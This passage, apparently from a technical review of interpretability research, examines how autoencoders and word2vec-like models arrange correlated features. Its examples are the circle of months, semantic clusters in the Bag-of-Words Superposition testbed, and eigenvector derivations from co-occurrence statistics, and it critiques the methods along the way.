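| December and February | 0.87 each | 0.144 each | 0.250 |
| November and March | 0.5 each | 0.083 each | 0.083 |
| October and April | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| September and May | −0.5 each | −0.083 each | 0.083 |
| August and June | −0.87 each | −0.144 each | 0.250 |
| July | −1 | −0.167 | 0.167 |

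The contributions add up to 1. July contributes as much as January does, because July's absence is good evidence for January.

The same network does badly on a month that occurs alone. If only January's bit is 1, the projection returns one sixth of it. The network then adds the learned constant, which here equals the average of 0.36, and outputs 0.52 for January and 0.50 for both December and February, which are absent. If only January and July are active, their contributions cancel, and the network outputs 0.36 for every month, as it does for an empty sample.

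*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) raises the general form of this problem. It grants that constructive interference helps to decode familiar pairs such as Christmas and December, but points out that reasoning may require unusual combinations such as "Christmas in July", which lack the familiar companions.

A ReLU can be useful even when the arrangement is circular. Suppose the months from November to March are active. The linear network outputs 0.98 for January, 0.90 for December and February, and 0.67 for November and March, which are reasonable values. But it also outputs −0.27 for July and −0.18 for June and August, which a ReLU corrects to zero. The outputs of 0.36 for October and April are false positives. A lower constant would reduce them but also weaken the outputs for the active months. Prieto and colleagues expect the two mechanisms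 to work together in this way whenever the data are only approximately low-rank.

### The data do not meet the rank condition

The generated data are only approximately low-rank. The rank-2 correlation structure that Prieto and colleagues attribute to the generator holds strictly for the log-odds alone, which depend only on cos θ and sin θ. The two remaining steps each add variance in other directions.

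Converting log-odds to probabilities flattens the top and bottom of the cosine, which adds components that rise and fall two or more times around the circle. At the default settings, these components account for about 7% of the total variance. The coin flips account for another 33%, and because they are independent, each adds variation to its own month that no other month shares. The basic circular pattern accounts for the remaining 60%.

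The coin flips preserve the circle because they add the same variance to every month. Their noise is independent, so it doesn't affect the covariance between different months and changes only the diagonal of the covariance matrix. By symmetry, it adds about 0.076 to every diagonal entry. This raises every eigenvalue by that amount and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged, so the principal components keep their directions and order.

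With the coin flips included, the two circular components each have a variance of about 0.90. The next two, which go through two cycles a year, each have about 0.16, and the other eight range from 0.076 to 0.087. The wide gap after the second component lets the network find the circle reliably from a finite sample.

These data don't reach the limit that the derivation describes, and the reconstruction is much less exact than in that ideal case. With two dimensions, the linear network reaches an R² of 0.65 for each month. On average, its output for a month is 0.65 higher when the month is present than when it is absent. Most of this difference still comes from interference from the other months, which provides 0.48, while the month's own signal provides 0.17. If the rank condition held, interference would provide 0.83.

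Shi and colleagues measure the benefit of superposition by comparing a reconstruction with the best one that uses only perpendicular directions at the same width. Here, the best perpendicular reconstruction would store two months and output the average for the other ten, giving a mean R² of 1/6. The circle's mean R² is almost four times as high.

This advantage depends on β, although the circle does not. At β = 0.5 the months are barely correlated, and the two circular components are only slightly larger than the rest, but with enough data the linear network would still learn the same circle, with the same Gram matrix. Its R² would be about 0.18, hardly more than the 1/6 that any two-dimensional projection achieves on twelve unrelated features of equal variance. A clean circle is therefore evidence about the pattern of correlations, but weak evidence about how accurately the network stores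 each feature.

The argument also assumes that the months are equally common. If some were much more frequent, the coin flips would add different amounts to different diagonal entries, and the principal components would give more weight to the months with more variance. The figure-of-eight data lack this symmetry because two of the features don't depend on the angle.

### Why the pairs take over

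Prieto and colleagues don't give a full mathematical account of when each arrangement wins, but for twelve months a rough comparison is possible. One candidate is the linear solution with the top m components. The other consists of m opposite pairs, read out with a ReLU, in which any months left over have no direction and the network outputs their average. The expected squared errors, added up over the twelve months, are:

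| m | Top m components, linear readout | m opposite pairs, ReLU readout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

In a narrow bottleneck, the pairs have a higher error than the circle because they leave months out. Two dimensions hold two pairs, or four months, while the circle gives some information about all twelve. At six dimensions, the pairs cover all twelve months and their error almost vanishes. Their error falls below the circle's near m = 5, close to where the trained networks changed. The agreement can't be exact, since a trained network may mix the two arrangements, and a ReLU would also lower the circle's error by removing negative outputs.

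The pairs work here because months that are six apart are both active in only 0.5% of samples, so they almost never cancel. Sparsity alone would not be enough, because two independent features that are each active 36% of the time would both be active in 13% of samples. Storing them as an opposite pair would be slightly worse than dropping one of them. Each month's best partner is the one on the other side of the year, so the calendar still influences the Gram matrix at this stage through the choice of partners.

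The activations can also contain a circle even when the feature directions don't form one. With six perpendicular pairs, the network stores six differences, such as January minus July. As θ goes around the year, the average values of these six differences trace a closed loop. PCA on the activations would show this loop, but PCA on the twelve directions would not.

The two arrangements correspond to the two types of superposition that Prieto and colleagues define. When the months form six pairs, the ReLU readout reaches an R² of about 0.98 and the best linear decoder only 0.77, so with a tolerance of 0.05 the months are in non-linear superposition. The linear score is well above the 0.5 expected for two independent features sharing one dimension, because a linear decoder can use the correlations between pairs.

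Prieto and colleagues call the circles in narrow networks linear superposition. In the two-dimensional case, a linear decoder reaches 0.65, which meets the definition only with a loose tolerance (ε of at least 0.35). The term here mainly describes how correlated features help to reconstruct one another without a non-linear step.

### The cost of long directions

The comparison so far counts only reconstruction error. Weight decay, a standard training technique, shrinks the weights slightly at every step. In plain gradient descent, this amounts to adding a penalty κ‖W‖² to the loss, where κ sets the strength of the penalty and ‖W‖² is the sum of all squared weights, which equals the sum of the squared lengths of all feature directions.

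Prieto and colleagues argue that the two mechanisms need different weight norms. When a ReLU filters out the interference, each feature's reconstruction must come entirely from its own direction, so each direction needs a length of about 1 and ‖W‖² is about d, the number of features. When the model projects onto m components, ‖W‖² is m. For the circle of twelve months, m is 2, and each direction has a squared length of only 1/6 because the other months supply the rest of the reconstruction. Weight decay therefore favors the projection, and more strongly the smaller m is relative to d.

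This saving is worthwhile only if the projection reconstructs the data reasonably well. In six dimensions, the pairs have an error of 0.06 and a total squared weight of 12, compared with 0.47 and 6 for the top six components. The pairs remain better until κ exceeds about 0.07. In two dimensions, the circle already has the lower error, so weight decay isn't needed to explain it. The weight-norm argument matters mainly at intermediate widths, where the network has room for pairs but the penalty can still favor shared structure.

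A stronger penalty also changes which components remain. Kunin and colleagues analyzed linear autoencoders with separate encoder and decoder weights and a penalty on both. They proved that, at the optimum, the penalty shrinks every principal component, small ones proportionally more, and removes those whose variance is below a threshold. In the tied network used here, the threshold is κ/2. For the months, any κ between about 0.32 and 1.8 would leave only the two circular components, however wide the bottleneck is. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks, but it shows how weight decay can make a wide network behave like a narrow one.

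The same work shows that the circle depends on the autoencoder's design. With separate encoder and decoder weights and no penalty, the loss determines only the subspace that the network keeps. The encoder can stretch or shear the stored vectors as long as the decoder reverses the change, so twelve months on a circle and twelve months on a long ellipse give the same loss. The angles between feature directions then depend partly on chance in training. The testbed avoids this ambiguity by using the same matrix W for both steps. Kunin and colleagues proved that the penalty has a similar effect, because it forces the decoder to be the transpose of the encoder.

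### Agreement between training runs

If correlations determine the geometry, networks that start from different random weights should end up with similar angles between the same features. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a related testbed. The network has no ReLU. It compresses evidence about k classes into m numbers and must then pick the class with the most evidence. The feature directions are the directions along which the network represents the classes.

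They trained networks on three kinds of data. In the uncorrelated data, each input is active independently. In the paired data, each input is active together with one from another class. In the global data, every sample has a random phase φ, and class j is active with probability p_base + A cos(φ + 2πj/k), so neighboring classes are often active together. This last rule closely resembles the months generator, with a cosine setting the probability directly.

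For each setting, Stevinson and colleagues trained ten networks and listed the cosines between all pairs of class directions in each one. They then correlated the lists of every two networks, which gives 45 comparisons. A score of 1 would mean that two networks agree on which classes are close together and which are far apart. Rotating a whole network's directions doesn't affect the score. The averages were:

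| Classes and dimensions | Uncorrelated | Paired | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 6, m = 2 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| k = 30, m = 10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| k = 90, m = 30 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Networks trained on uncorrelated data could learn the same shape despite their low scores. Two networks could both arrange their classes in a regular hexagon but in different orders, because nothing in the data determines which class belongs at which corner. Circular correlations fix the order by determining which classes are neighbors.

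Pairing has a weaker effect, probably because it directly involves few of the angles. With six classes, 3 of the 15 pairs of classes are coupled, but with 90 classes only 45 of 4,005 are, and the score is not far above that of uncorrelated data. The global rule relates every class to every other, and its scores decline as the number of classes grows but stay high. These networks classify their input instead of reconstructing it, so the influence of circular correlations on the geometry isn't limited to autoencoders.

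## Binary word vectors from real text

The months generator has a single hidden cause, the angle, and all twelve of its features are equally common. In real text, word frequencies differ enormously, and words occur together for many different reasons. Prieto and colleagues built Bag-of-Words Superposition (BOWS) to test whether a ReLU autoencoder still uses constructive interference under these conditions.

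### From articles to binary vectors

The main version uses WikiText-103. According to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, this collection contains over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia articles with "Good" or "Featured" status. The construction has four steps:

1. Divide the text into records. A record here is one line of the file, usually a paragraph.
2. Remove very common words such as "the", and keep the 10,000 most frequent of the remaining words as the vocabulary.
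3. Turn each record into a vector of 10,000 bits. Bit i is 1 if word i occurs in the record and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Combine 20 consecutive records with a logical OR, so that bit i of the resulting sample is 1 if word i occurs in at least one of them.

A small example uses a six-word vocabulary and two records. The first record is "The Beatles sent their fans a Christmas record every December", and the second is "The album, like the album before it, was made in London".

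| | album | Beatles | Christmas | December | goal | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First record | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second record | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both, after the OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

"Album" occurs twice in the second record but still gets a 1. After the OR, the sample no longer shows which words shared a sentence.

A window of 20 records averages about 1,100 tokens, so a sample covers roughly two pages of text and probably has a few hundred active bits. The ReLU autoencoder compresses the 10,000 bits to m numbers, and the widths studied include m = 200 and m = 800. Prieto and colleagues trained each network on 1.6 million samples for 20 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 1,024, which is about 32,000 steps. The learning rate started at 0.001 and fell along a cosine curve.

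The researcher controls the vocabulary, the number of records per sample, the width and the training settings, while the word frequencies and correlations come from Wikipedia's text. The number of records per sample also affects the correlations, because words count as occurring together if they appear anywhere in the same sample. Suppose a tenth of the text is about football, and two football words each occur in 5% of the football records but never in the same one. With one record per sample, the correlation between the two words is slightly negative. With 20 records per sample, all on one subject, it is about 0.61. Combining records with OR therefore makes the data closer to a description of topics than of which words share a paragraph.

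### Clusters and the width of the bottleneck

To see whether related words get similar directions, Prieto and colleagues plotted the 4,000 most frequent words in two dimensions with UMAP, measuring similarity by the cosine between directions. They used word categories only to color the plot. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the categories, and the researchers checked and corrected them by hand.

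At m = 200, words of the same category formed visible clusters, some with smaller groups inside them. Among the scientific words, for example, those for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology each had their own region. With 50 words per dimension, the network can't give each word its own direction, and sharing directions among words that occur together causes the least error.

By m = 800, the clusters were much weaker in networks trained without weight decay, but still visible in networks trained with a weight decay of 4. This fits the argument from the example of the twelve months that sharing directions needs shorter weight vectors than filtering out interference word by word. However, 4 is a high setting, and Prieto and colleagues used 0.05 for a small transformer in the same work. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the effect of weight decay depends on the optimizer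 and the loss. We also can't tell from comparing 0 with 4 how much decay the clusters need.

Such structure may also have sources other than a narrow bottleneck. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) studies networks trained on next-token prediction, using classes that share two, one or none of their hidden attributes. Early in training, classes that shared more attributes had more similar representations. Later, the representations of all classes moved toward being equally far apart. Raising the hidden dimension from 4 to 32 strengthened the early semantic structure, whereas BOWS clusters weaken as the network gets wider. The tasks differ, since a network that predicts one class doesn't have to reproduce its input, as a BOWS network does. Still, it may be worth examining wide BOWS networks during training as well as at the end, because clusters could form early and then dissolve.

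### The circle of months

The months in WikiText have circular correlations like those in the generated data. PCA on the twelve month bits alone, without a network, gives a circle in calendar order. The directions the autoencoder learned for the months also form a circle in that order. Its directions for season and holiday words, such as "summer" and "Christmas", point toward the months those words occur with.

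The distinction between a circle in the data and a circle in the directions matters for language models. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) separates shapes that come from features being active together from shapes that come from the angles between feature directions. It found shapes of the first kind for dates and colors in a sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemini, using only the activity of the learned features. In BOWS, anyone can check for both kinds, because W contains the directions and the data contain the activity.

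Prieto and colleagues also fitted a linear decoder, without a ReLU, to the network's activations. It recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, and no two months' directions were perpendicular. By their definition, the months are in linear superposition.

This score is too high unless the directions extend well beyond the plane of the circle. The generated months were strongly correlated but reached only 0.65 in two dimensions, and twelve words could reach 0.98 in a plane only if they were nearly duplicates of one another. A plot of the first three principal components shows the months rippling up and down as they go around the circle. The two-dimensional plot shows the largest shared pattern in the directions, but much of the information that distinguishes January from February lies outside that plane.

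The definition is also easy to satisfy here. Any nonzero overlap counts, and a decoder that uses all m numbers can subtract the influence of other words. A score of 0.98 shows that a linear readout can recover the months, but it doesn't measure how much the months help to reconstruct one another.

In BOWS, the months form a circle because the network compresses twelve separate yes-or-no features, each with its own direction. Some researchers have taken similar circles in language models as evidence that a model represents the month as one two-dimensional feature, but the shape alone isn't enough to tell which description is right.

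### Reconstruction with and without context

The most direct evidence for constructive interference comes from comparing two reconstructions of the same word, one where the word is the only active bit in the input and one where it occurs in a real passage. Nothing interferes with the word when it is alone, so that reconstruction would be better if interference only made reconstruction worse.

The results were worse for "Beatles", which, like the surnames of the band's members, had a validation R² above 0.5 but scored close to zero when it was the only active word. In 81% of the validation samples that contain "Beatles", the reconstruction was better in context than in isolation.

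Invented numbers illustrate how this works. Suppose the direction for "Beatles" has a squared length of 0.4, three related words each overlap with it by 0.2, and the learned constant is −0.4. Ignoring all other words, the outputs are:

| Active words | Sum before the ReLU | Output for "Beatles" |
|---|---|---|
| "Beatles" alone | 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 | 0 |
| "Beatles" and the three related words | 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.6 |
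| Two related words, without "Beatles" | 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 | 0 |
| One related word, without "Beatles" | 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 | 0 |
| Three related words, without "Beatles" | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.2 |

The related words supply most of the evidence, and the negative constant and the ReLU suppress most of the false positives. Both mechanisms act on the same word, whereas one or the other usually dominated in the generated months. As a result, the output for "Beatles" is weak in an unusual passage.

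"Christmas" is a milder case. It is frequent enough that the network gives it a long direction and detects it even in unrelated passages, but when the word appears alone, its output is only 0.2 instead of the target of 1. Words such as "December" and "Day" raise the output, and context again helps in 81% of samples. When a passage mentions many months without "Christmas", their contributions nearly cancel. A circular arrangement of the months would produce this, because the overlaps of "Christmas" with the winter and summer months have opposite signs.

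At the other extreme, context improved the reconstruction of "mbar" (millibar, a unit of air pressure) in every validation sample that contained it. The words "inHg" (inches of mercury) and "barometric" contributed to the improvement. Articles on storms tend to give pressure in both millibars and inches of mercury.

The comparison with an isolated word probably exaggerates the benefit. Training samples rarely, if ever, have only one active word. They normally have hundreds, and if these add a small positive amount to an output on average, training lowers the learned constant to compensate. In the isolated test the constant is still low but the other words' contribution is missing, so the output would fall even if no particular word supported the target. Replacing the related words in a passage with unrelated words of similar frequency would be a fairer test. Prieto and colleagues partly address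 this by identifying which words contribute, and for all three targets these words have an obvious connection to the target.

### How many words are in linear superposition

Prieto and colleagues then tested the whole vocabulary in a network with m = 800, using 0.5 as the required score. The 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. The remaining 5,405 of the 10,000 words must mostly be ones that the network could not recover to this standard even with its ReLU, since exactly perpendicular directions are unlikely with so many words.

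The ReLU is therefore essential for most of the words this network recovers. Linear superposition is common only among frequent words, and even there the count is weak evidence for constructive interference. A linear autoencoder trained on 10,000 independent words would give its 800 dimensions to the 800 words with the most variance, and a linear decoder could recover all of them perfectly. One would therefore expect a linear readout to work for 522 frequent words at m = 800 even without correlations. Some of these words may depend heavily on correlated words for their reconstruction, but others may each have a dimension almost to themselves and overlap only slightly with the rest.

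A simple control could separate the two explanations. Shuffling each word's column of bits across the samples would keep every word's frequency but destroy the correlations between words. If a network trained on the shuffled data had about as many linearly readable words as one trained on the original data, frequency would explain the count.

Frequency also affects how long a group of words keeps its shape as the network gets wider. Prieto and colleagues compared how much the directions overlap within two groups, the months and the first ten Roman numerals. They measured overlap as the square root of the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries in the group's part of the Gram matrix, which is zero when all the directions are perpendicular.

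In narrow networks, the months and the numerals were each arranged in order. As the width m increased, the months became nearly perpendicular to one another while the numerals still formed an ordered curve. Numerals are rarer in the text, so confusing two of them adds less to the total error, and the network uses additional dimensions to separate more frequent words first.

The measure depends on the lengths of the directions as well as their angles, so it would also be close to zero for a group that the network had dropped. The numerals still appear in order in the plots, which is evidence that the network has not dropped them. The plots also show that, at a single width, the network can have separated one group of words completely while another group still shares directions, so no single description covers how it arranges its features.

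### Longer passages

If constructive interference depends on shared structure in the data, it should become more useful when samples cover more text. Prieto and colleagues varied the number of records per sample and measured how closely a linear map from the activations could reproduce the ReLU network's output. They scored the map by the fraction of variance it explained, which is 1 for an exact match and 0 if the map does no better than a constant. This fraction rose with the number of records per sample, while the number of PCA components needed to capture 95% of the variance in the data fell.

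This agrees with their account, but longer samples also have more active words, and even independent features favor PCA-like solutions when they are active more often. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of stronger correlations from that of higher density. Shuffled columns would help here too, since they would raise the density by the same amount without adding any correlations.

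The score also compares the linear map with the network, not with the text, so a network that reconstructs a word badly can still get a high score if a linear map can copy its output. A rising score means that the network behaves more like a linear one, even if its reconstructions haven't improved.

### Clusters of badly reconstructed words

A network can arrange words by meaning even when it reconstructs them poorly. When Prieto and colleagues plotted only the words with an R² below 0.3, the words still formed semantic clusters. At m = 200, the network only partly reconstructed many words in the scientific cluster, although it had placed them among the right neighbors.

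For example, a network may lack the capacity to represent a rare chemical term separately but still have directions that many chemistry words share. If it gives the term a short direction within that shared space, the term's output rises slightly whenever a passage is about chemistry. This lowers the error a little and puts the term in the chemistry cluster, although the output doesn't indicate whether the term itself occurred. Prieto and colleagues describe such a placement as a best guess based on the surrounding features.

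The plotting method makes these words more prominent. Cosine ignores length, so a word with a very short direction gets a point like any other, even though the lengths here contain much of the information about how well the network represents each word. A neat cluster in a language model therefore doesn't show that the model represents each member accurately.

### Overlap between training and validation samples

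The number of samples indicates that Prieto and colleagues cut the text into overlapping 20-line windows. Hugging Face lists 1,801,350 lines in the training part of WikiText-103. The BOWS version has 1,621,198 training samples and 180,133 validation samples, or 1,801,331 in total. This total is 19 less than the number of lines, and equals the number of 20-line windows one gets by moving the window down one line at a time. Neighboring samples would then share 19 of their 20 lines.

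The match also implies that windows must run across the boundary from one article to the next, since otherwise there would be fewer of them, and that the line count includes blank lines and headings. The documentation of GluonNLP, a text-processing library, lists 3,760 lines for the validation part of WikiText-103 when blank lines are kept, as Hugging Face does. In the documentation's examples, the first line of the validation part is blank, and another contains only the title *Homarus gammarus*, the European lobster. Some of the 20 records in a sample are therefore empty or nearly empty.

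The larger issue is how the samples were divided into training and validation sets. The counts correspond to a 90/10 split but fit either of two procedures:

- If the split was random, each validation window had a 90% chance that the window one line above it was in the training set, and the same chance for the window one line below. About 99% of validation windows would then share 19 of their 20 records with at least one training window.
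- If the first 90% of the windows went to training and the rest to validation, only the first 19 validation windows would share any records with the training set.

With a random split, the validation scores would be a poor measure of performance on new text. If a surname occurs in only one article, always near the name of the same football club, the network could learn this pairing from the training windows and then score well on nearly identical validation windows, but the pairing would be useless on other articles. Scores for rare words would be the least reliable, and "Beatles" is one of the less frequent words for which Prieto and colleagues report a validation score. Overlap should matter less for months, which occur in many articles.

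Overlapping windows also reduce the independent evidence under either procedure. A single mention of "Beatles" usually appears in 20 samples, so the 81% figure is based on far fewer separate passages than samples, and a few long articles about the band could largely determine it. The 1.8 million windows contain only as much text as about 90,000 non-overlapping windows, while the network has about 2 million weights at m = 200 and 8 million at m = 800.

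This problem affects the geometry less, since the clusters and circles come from the weights and not from validation scores. Prieto and colleagues also repeated the experiment on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, again with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. They combined 10 records per sample and moved the window by 10 records each time, so no record appeared in two samples. Semantic clusters formed again, and the days of the week lay in a circle in PCA on both the data and the learned directions. This makes it unlikely that overlapping windows or Wikipedia's style produced the shapes, but it doesn't show how high the WikiText scores would be on unseen articles.

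### What the design leaves out

BOWS has ground-truth features because Prieto and colleagues define each word as a feature. However, a word can have several meanings, and a concept can take several words to express. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) shows how much a word's multiple meanings can matter for the months. In text8, a lowercase sample of Wikipedia, "may" occurs 19,115 times, about six times as often as the other months, mostly because it is also a verb. Keeping only the occurrences next to a number or another month left 3,129, or 16.4%. After this correction, the paper's prediction of the cosines between the months improved from 0.90 to 0.96.

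The BOWS vocabulary appears to distinguish capital letters, judging by words such as "Day" and "inHg". This would remove most of the trouble with "May", but it would also make "goal" and "Goal" separate features. "New York" is two features, and the network has to learn from the data that they belong together. The testbed is still valid, since the network does have to store these 10,000 bits. But the features are strings of letters, so their correlations partly reflect spelling and typography, and this may explain some of what looks like an arrangement of concepts.

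The BOWS network also receives its features as inputs, whereas a language model has to compute features such as whether a passage is sarcastic or a number is a date. Discarding word order and counts removes grammar, emphasis and negation. Prieto and colleagues reproduced the clusters and the circle in a two-layer transformer that receives the words in order, but its task was still to report which words had occurred.

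Using the same matrix W for encoding and decoding also restricts the network, because it makes the overlap between two words symmetric. A passage that contains "mbar" almost certainly contains "pressure", but most passages with "pressure" have nothing to do with millibars. Ideally, "mbar" would raise the output for "pressure" a lot, and "pressure" would raise the output for "mbar" only slightly. With shared weights, the two contributions must be equal, and the network can compensate only through the lengths of the directions and the learned constants. Separate weights would remove this restriction, but in linear networks without weight decay they also leave the angles partly undetermined. Prieto and colleagues suggest separate weights for future work.

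Finally, the evidence for the clusters is mostly two-dimensional plots. Prieto and colleagues saw similar clusters when they repeated the UMAP plot with t-SNE and PaCMAP, so the clusters aren't peculiar to UMAP. But all three methods are designed to keep neighbors together, which can make groups look more separate than they are in the full space. Deciding whether clusters have "weakened" between two plots is also partly subjective.

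A numerical score would be more convincing here. One could find each word's ten nearest neighbors in all m dimensions, count how many share its category, and compare this with the count after shuffling the category labels. One could then measure how fast the clusters fade between m = 200 and m = 800, and how much weight decay preserving them takes.

### The objection from latent semantic analysis

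Latent semantic analysis, a text retrieval method from 1990, starts with a table of which words occur in which documents and keeps only its largest components. Words that occur in similar documents get similar vectors. If each word's average is first subtracted from the table, this is PCA, and a linear autoencoder trained on BOWS data would learn the same subspace. Later word vectors, which also compress tables of co-occurrences, have similar clusters. The BOWS results may therefore show only that related words end up together when one compresses a table of words and documents.

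Prieto and colleagues accept that a fully linear autoencoder would be expected to arrange the months in a circle. Their claim is about the ReLU network, which could have filtered out interference by spreading related words apart, as earlier work on independent features gave reason to expect. Instead, it kept the linear arrangement for some words while still using its ReLU to suppress false positives.

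This reply succeeds on the question the testbed was built to answer. *sae feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, an AI alignment forum post, argues that a list of a model's features would not fully explain its activations, even if every feature were perfectly interpretable, because the placement of the feature directions has structure of its own. Superposition as studied with independent features does not explain why "astronomy" should lie near "chemistry". BOWS provides an explanation within superposition. Latent semantic analysis could not have done so, because it has no ReLU and no alternative way of storing the words.

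The objection still partly applies to the shapes themselves. They are clearest in narrow networks and with strong weight decay, where the ReLU network behaves most like a linear one and the older method would have predicted them. The clusters fade in wider networks without weight decay, where the ReLU has a larger effect. The new findings are mainly about the range between these extremes, where one network uses both mechanisms and words such as "Beatles" depend on both. One could measure how much of the geometry latent semantic analysis already predicts by comparing the Gram matrices of linear and ReLU networks, as with the generated months, but for one group of words at a time.

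## Word statistics edited by hand

Latent semantic analysis and related methods turn a table of word counts into a vector for each word. These methods are simple enough that researchers can derive the geometry of the vectors mathematically from the counts and see how it changes when they edit some of the counts. Karkada and colleagues did both for the months of the year.

### The table that word vectors compress

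Their data come from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of the 25,000 most frequent words. Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and let P_ij be the frequency with which words i and j occur within 16 words of each other, where closer pairs count for more. The normalized co-occurrence matrix M* compares P_ij with P_i P_j, the value expected if words were scattered independently:

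M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

An older measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), is the logarithm of the ratio P_ij/(P_i P_j). The two are nearly equal when the ratio is close to 1, but M* always stays between −2 and 2:

| P_ij/(P_i P_j) | M*_ij | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −∞ |
| 1/2 | −0.67 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.64 | 2.30 |

The connection to neural networks comes from word2vec, a widely used program for making word vectors. It trains the vectors to distinguish pairs of words that occur near each other in text from randomly drawn pairs, with k random pairs for every real one. The inner product of two vectors serves as the log-odds that the pair is real. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that the best value for this inner product is log(P_ij/(P_i P_j)) − log k, which is the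 PMI minus a constant, because a pair appears among the real pairs in proportion to P_ij and among the random ones in proportion to k P_i P_j. Training therefore pushes the vectors toward reproducing a table of PMI values, although word2vec never builds one.

This derivation assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions to set every inner product independently. In practice there are far fewer dimensions than words, and Levy and Goldberg did not determine which approximation training produces. It can't be a plain least-squares fit to the PMI table, because PMI goes to minus infinity as two words' co-occurrence approaches zero, and such a fit would use most of its capacity on pairs that hardly ever occur together.

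Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved a close approximation of the problem. They replaced the word2vec loss with a fourth-order approximation and chose weights that stop very frequent pairs from dominating. Up to constants, the loss then becomes

Σ_ij (⟨w_i, w_j⟩ − M*_ij)²

so the Gram matrix of the word vectors should match M* as closely as m dimensions allow. An eigenvector of M* is a pattern of values across the vocabulary, and its eigenvalue measures how strong the pattern is. Leaving out a pattern with eigenvalue λ adds λ² to the loss, so the best vectors keep the m patterns with the largest positive eigenvalues. Word i's coordinate for a pattern φ is √λ φ(i). Gradient descent learns the patterns one after another, starting with the strongest. On two billion tokens of Wikipedia,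 the simplified model closely matched word2vec in its learning curves, the patterns it learned and its benchmark scores.

For the experiments with months, Karkada and colleagues therefore skipped the training and computed the eigenvectors directly.

### Why distance alone produces waves

The derivation of the circle rests on one assumption, which is that M*_ij for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January and February then have the same entry as November and December. Call this entry C(r) for months r steps apart, and number the months from 0 to 11. The eigenvectors follow in four steps:

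1. Give each month j the value cos(30°·nj), a wave that completes n cycles in a year.
2. Multiply these values by M*. Each month's new value is a weighted sum of all the old values, and the months r steps before and after month i have the same weight C(r).
3. The two values at distance r from month i add up to cos(30°·n(i − r)) + cos(30°·n(i + r)) = 2 cos(30°·nr) cos(30°·ni). This is month i's own old value times a factor that is the same for every month.
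4. The multiplication therefore returns the same wave, scaled by λ_n = Σ_r C(r) cos(30°·nr), where the sum runs over all twelve months.

The wave is thus an eigenvector. The sine wave with the same n is another, with the same eigenvalue, so for n from 1 to 5 the waves come in pairs. The constant pattern (n = 0) drops out when the vectors are centered. Each pair gives month i two coordinates,

√(λ_n/6) · (cos(30°·ni), sin(30°·ni)),

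and for n = 1 these place the twelve months evenly around a circle in calendar order.

C(r) determines whether that circle is the most visible shape. The slowest wave, which cycles once a year, has similar values for neighboring months, so the large entries in M* for those months add up in λ_n. A fast wave changes sign between neighbors, so the large entries partly cancel. So if co-occurrence declines steadily with distance, the once-a-year wave has the largest eigenvalue.

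Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential decline fits the months well. They place the year on an interval of length 2 and let co-occurrence fall as exp(−Δx/σ), where Δx is the distance between two months and σ sets how far the association reaches. They also add the contributions from earlier and later years, since a passage about April may refer to the previous January or the next one. As the number of points around the year grows, the amplitude of wave n approaches

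a_n = √(2σ/(1 + σ²k_n²)), with k_n = πn.

For σ = 1, which corresponds to six months, the first three amplitudes are 0.43, 0.22 and 0.15. The finite version of the formula, for exactly twelve months, puts about 61% of the variance in the circle. If the association reaches only about half a month (σ = 0.1), the share falls to 26%. The circle still has the largest share, but most of the differences between months then lie outside its plane.

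The third principal component belongs to the second wave, which rises and falls twice a year, so the circle looks like a saddle in a three-dimensional plot. Researchers had already noticed this shape in language models and compared it to a Pringles chip. The exponential fit fails for the entries that compare a month with itself, but this shifts every eigenvalue by the same amount, as the coin flips did in the generated months, so the order of the waves doesn't change.

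A similar derivation covers sequences that don't wrap around, such as the years from 1700 to 2020. The waves then complete a non-integer number of cycles, and the years form an open, rippled curve. The word vectors follow the predicted curves except for kinks at the two world wars. Those years come up so often in Wikipedia that their co-occurrences don't depend only on how far apart the years are.

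The theory is simplest if M* has no negative eigenvalues, but in the Wikipedia data about half of its eigenvalues are negative. Karkada and colleagues show that the waves still appear under a weaker assumption. Their formula gives the frequencies and relative amplitudes correctly but usually gets the overall scale wrong.

### Deleting the links between months

So far the circle has depended on how often the months co-occur. In the deletion experiment, Karkada and colleagues set P_ij to P_i P_j for every pair of months, which makes the corresponding entries of M* zero. In the edited table, December and January are no more closely associated than two unrelated words. The edit changes 144 of the table's 625 million entries.

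After this edit, the months still formed a circle in the correct order in word vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The inner products between the months' vectors closely matched the entries that the researchers had deleted.

The missing information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. "December" and "January" have similar entries for thousands of such words, so they get similar vectors without any direct link between them.

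Two smaller experiments support this explanation. In the first, Karkada and colleagues kept only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with zeros between the months, and recovered the correct order. With 100 seasonal words the reconstruction was very good, and the error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of added words. In the second, they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen". The months then had no clear order, so the added words must vary with the season.

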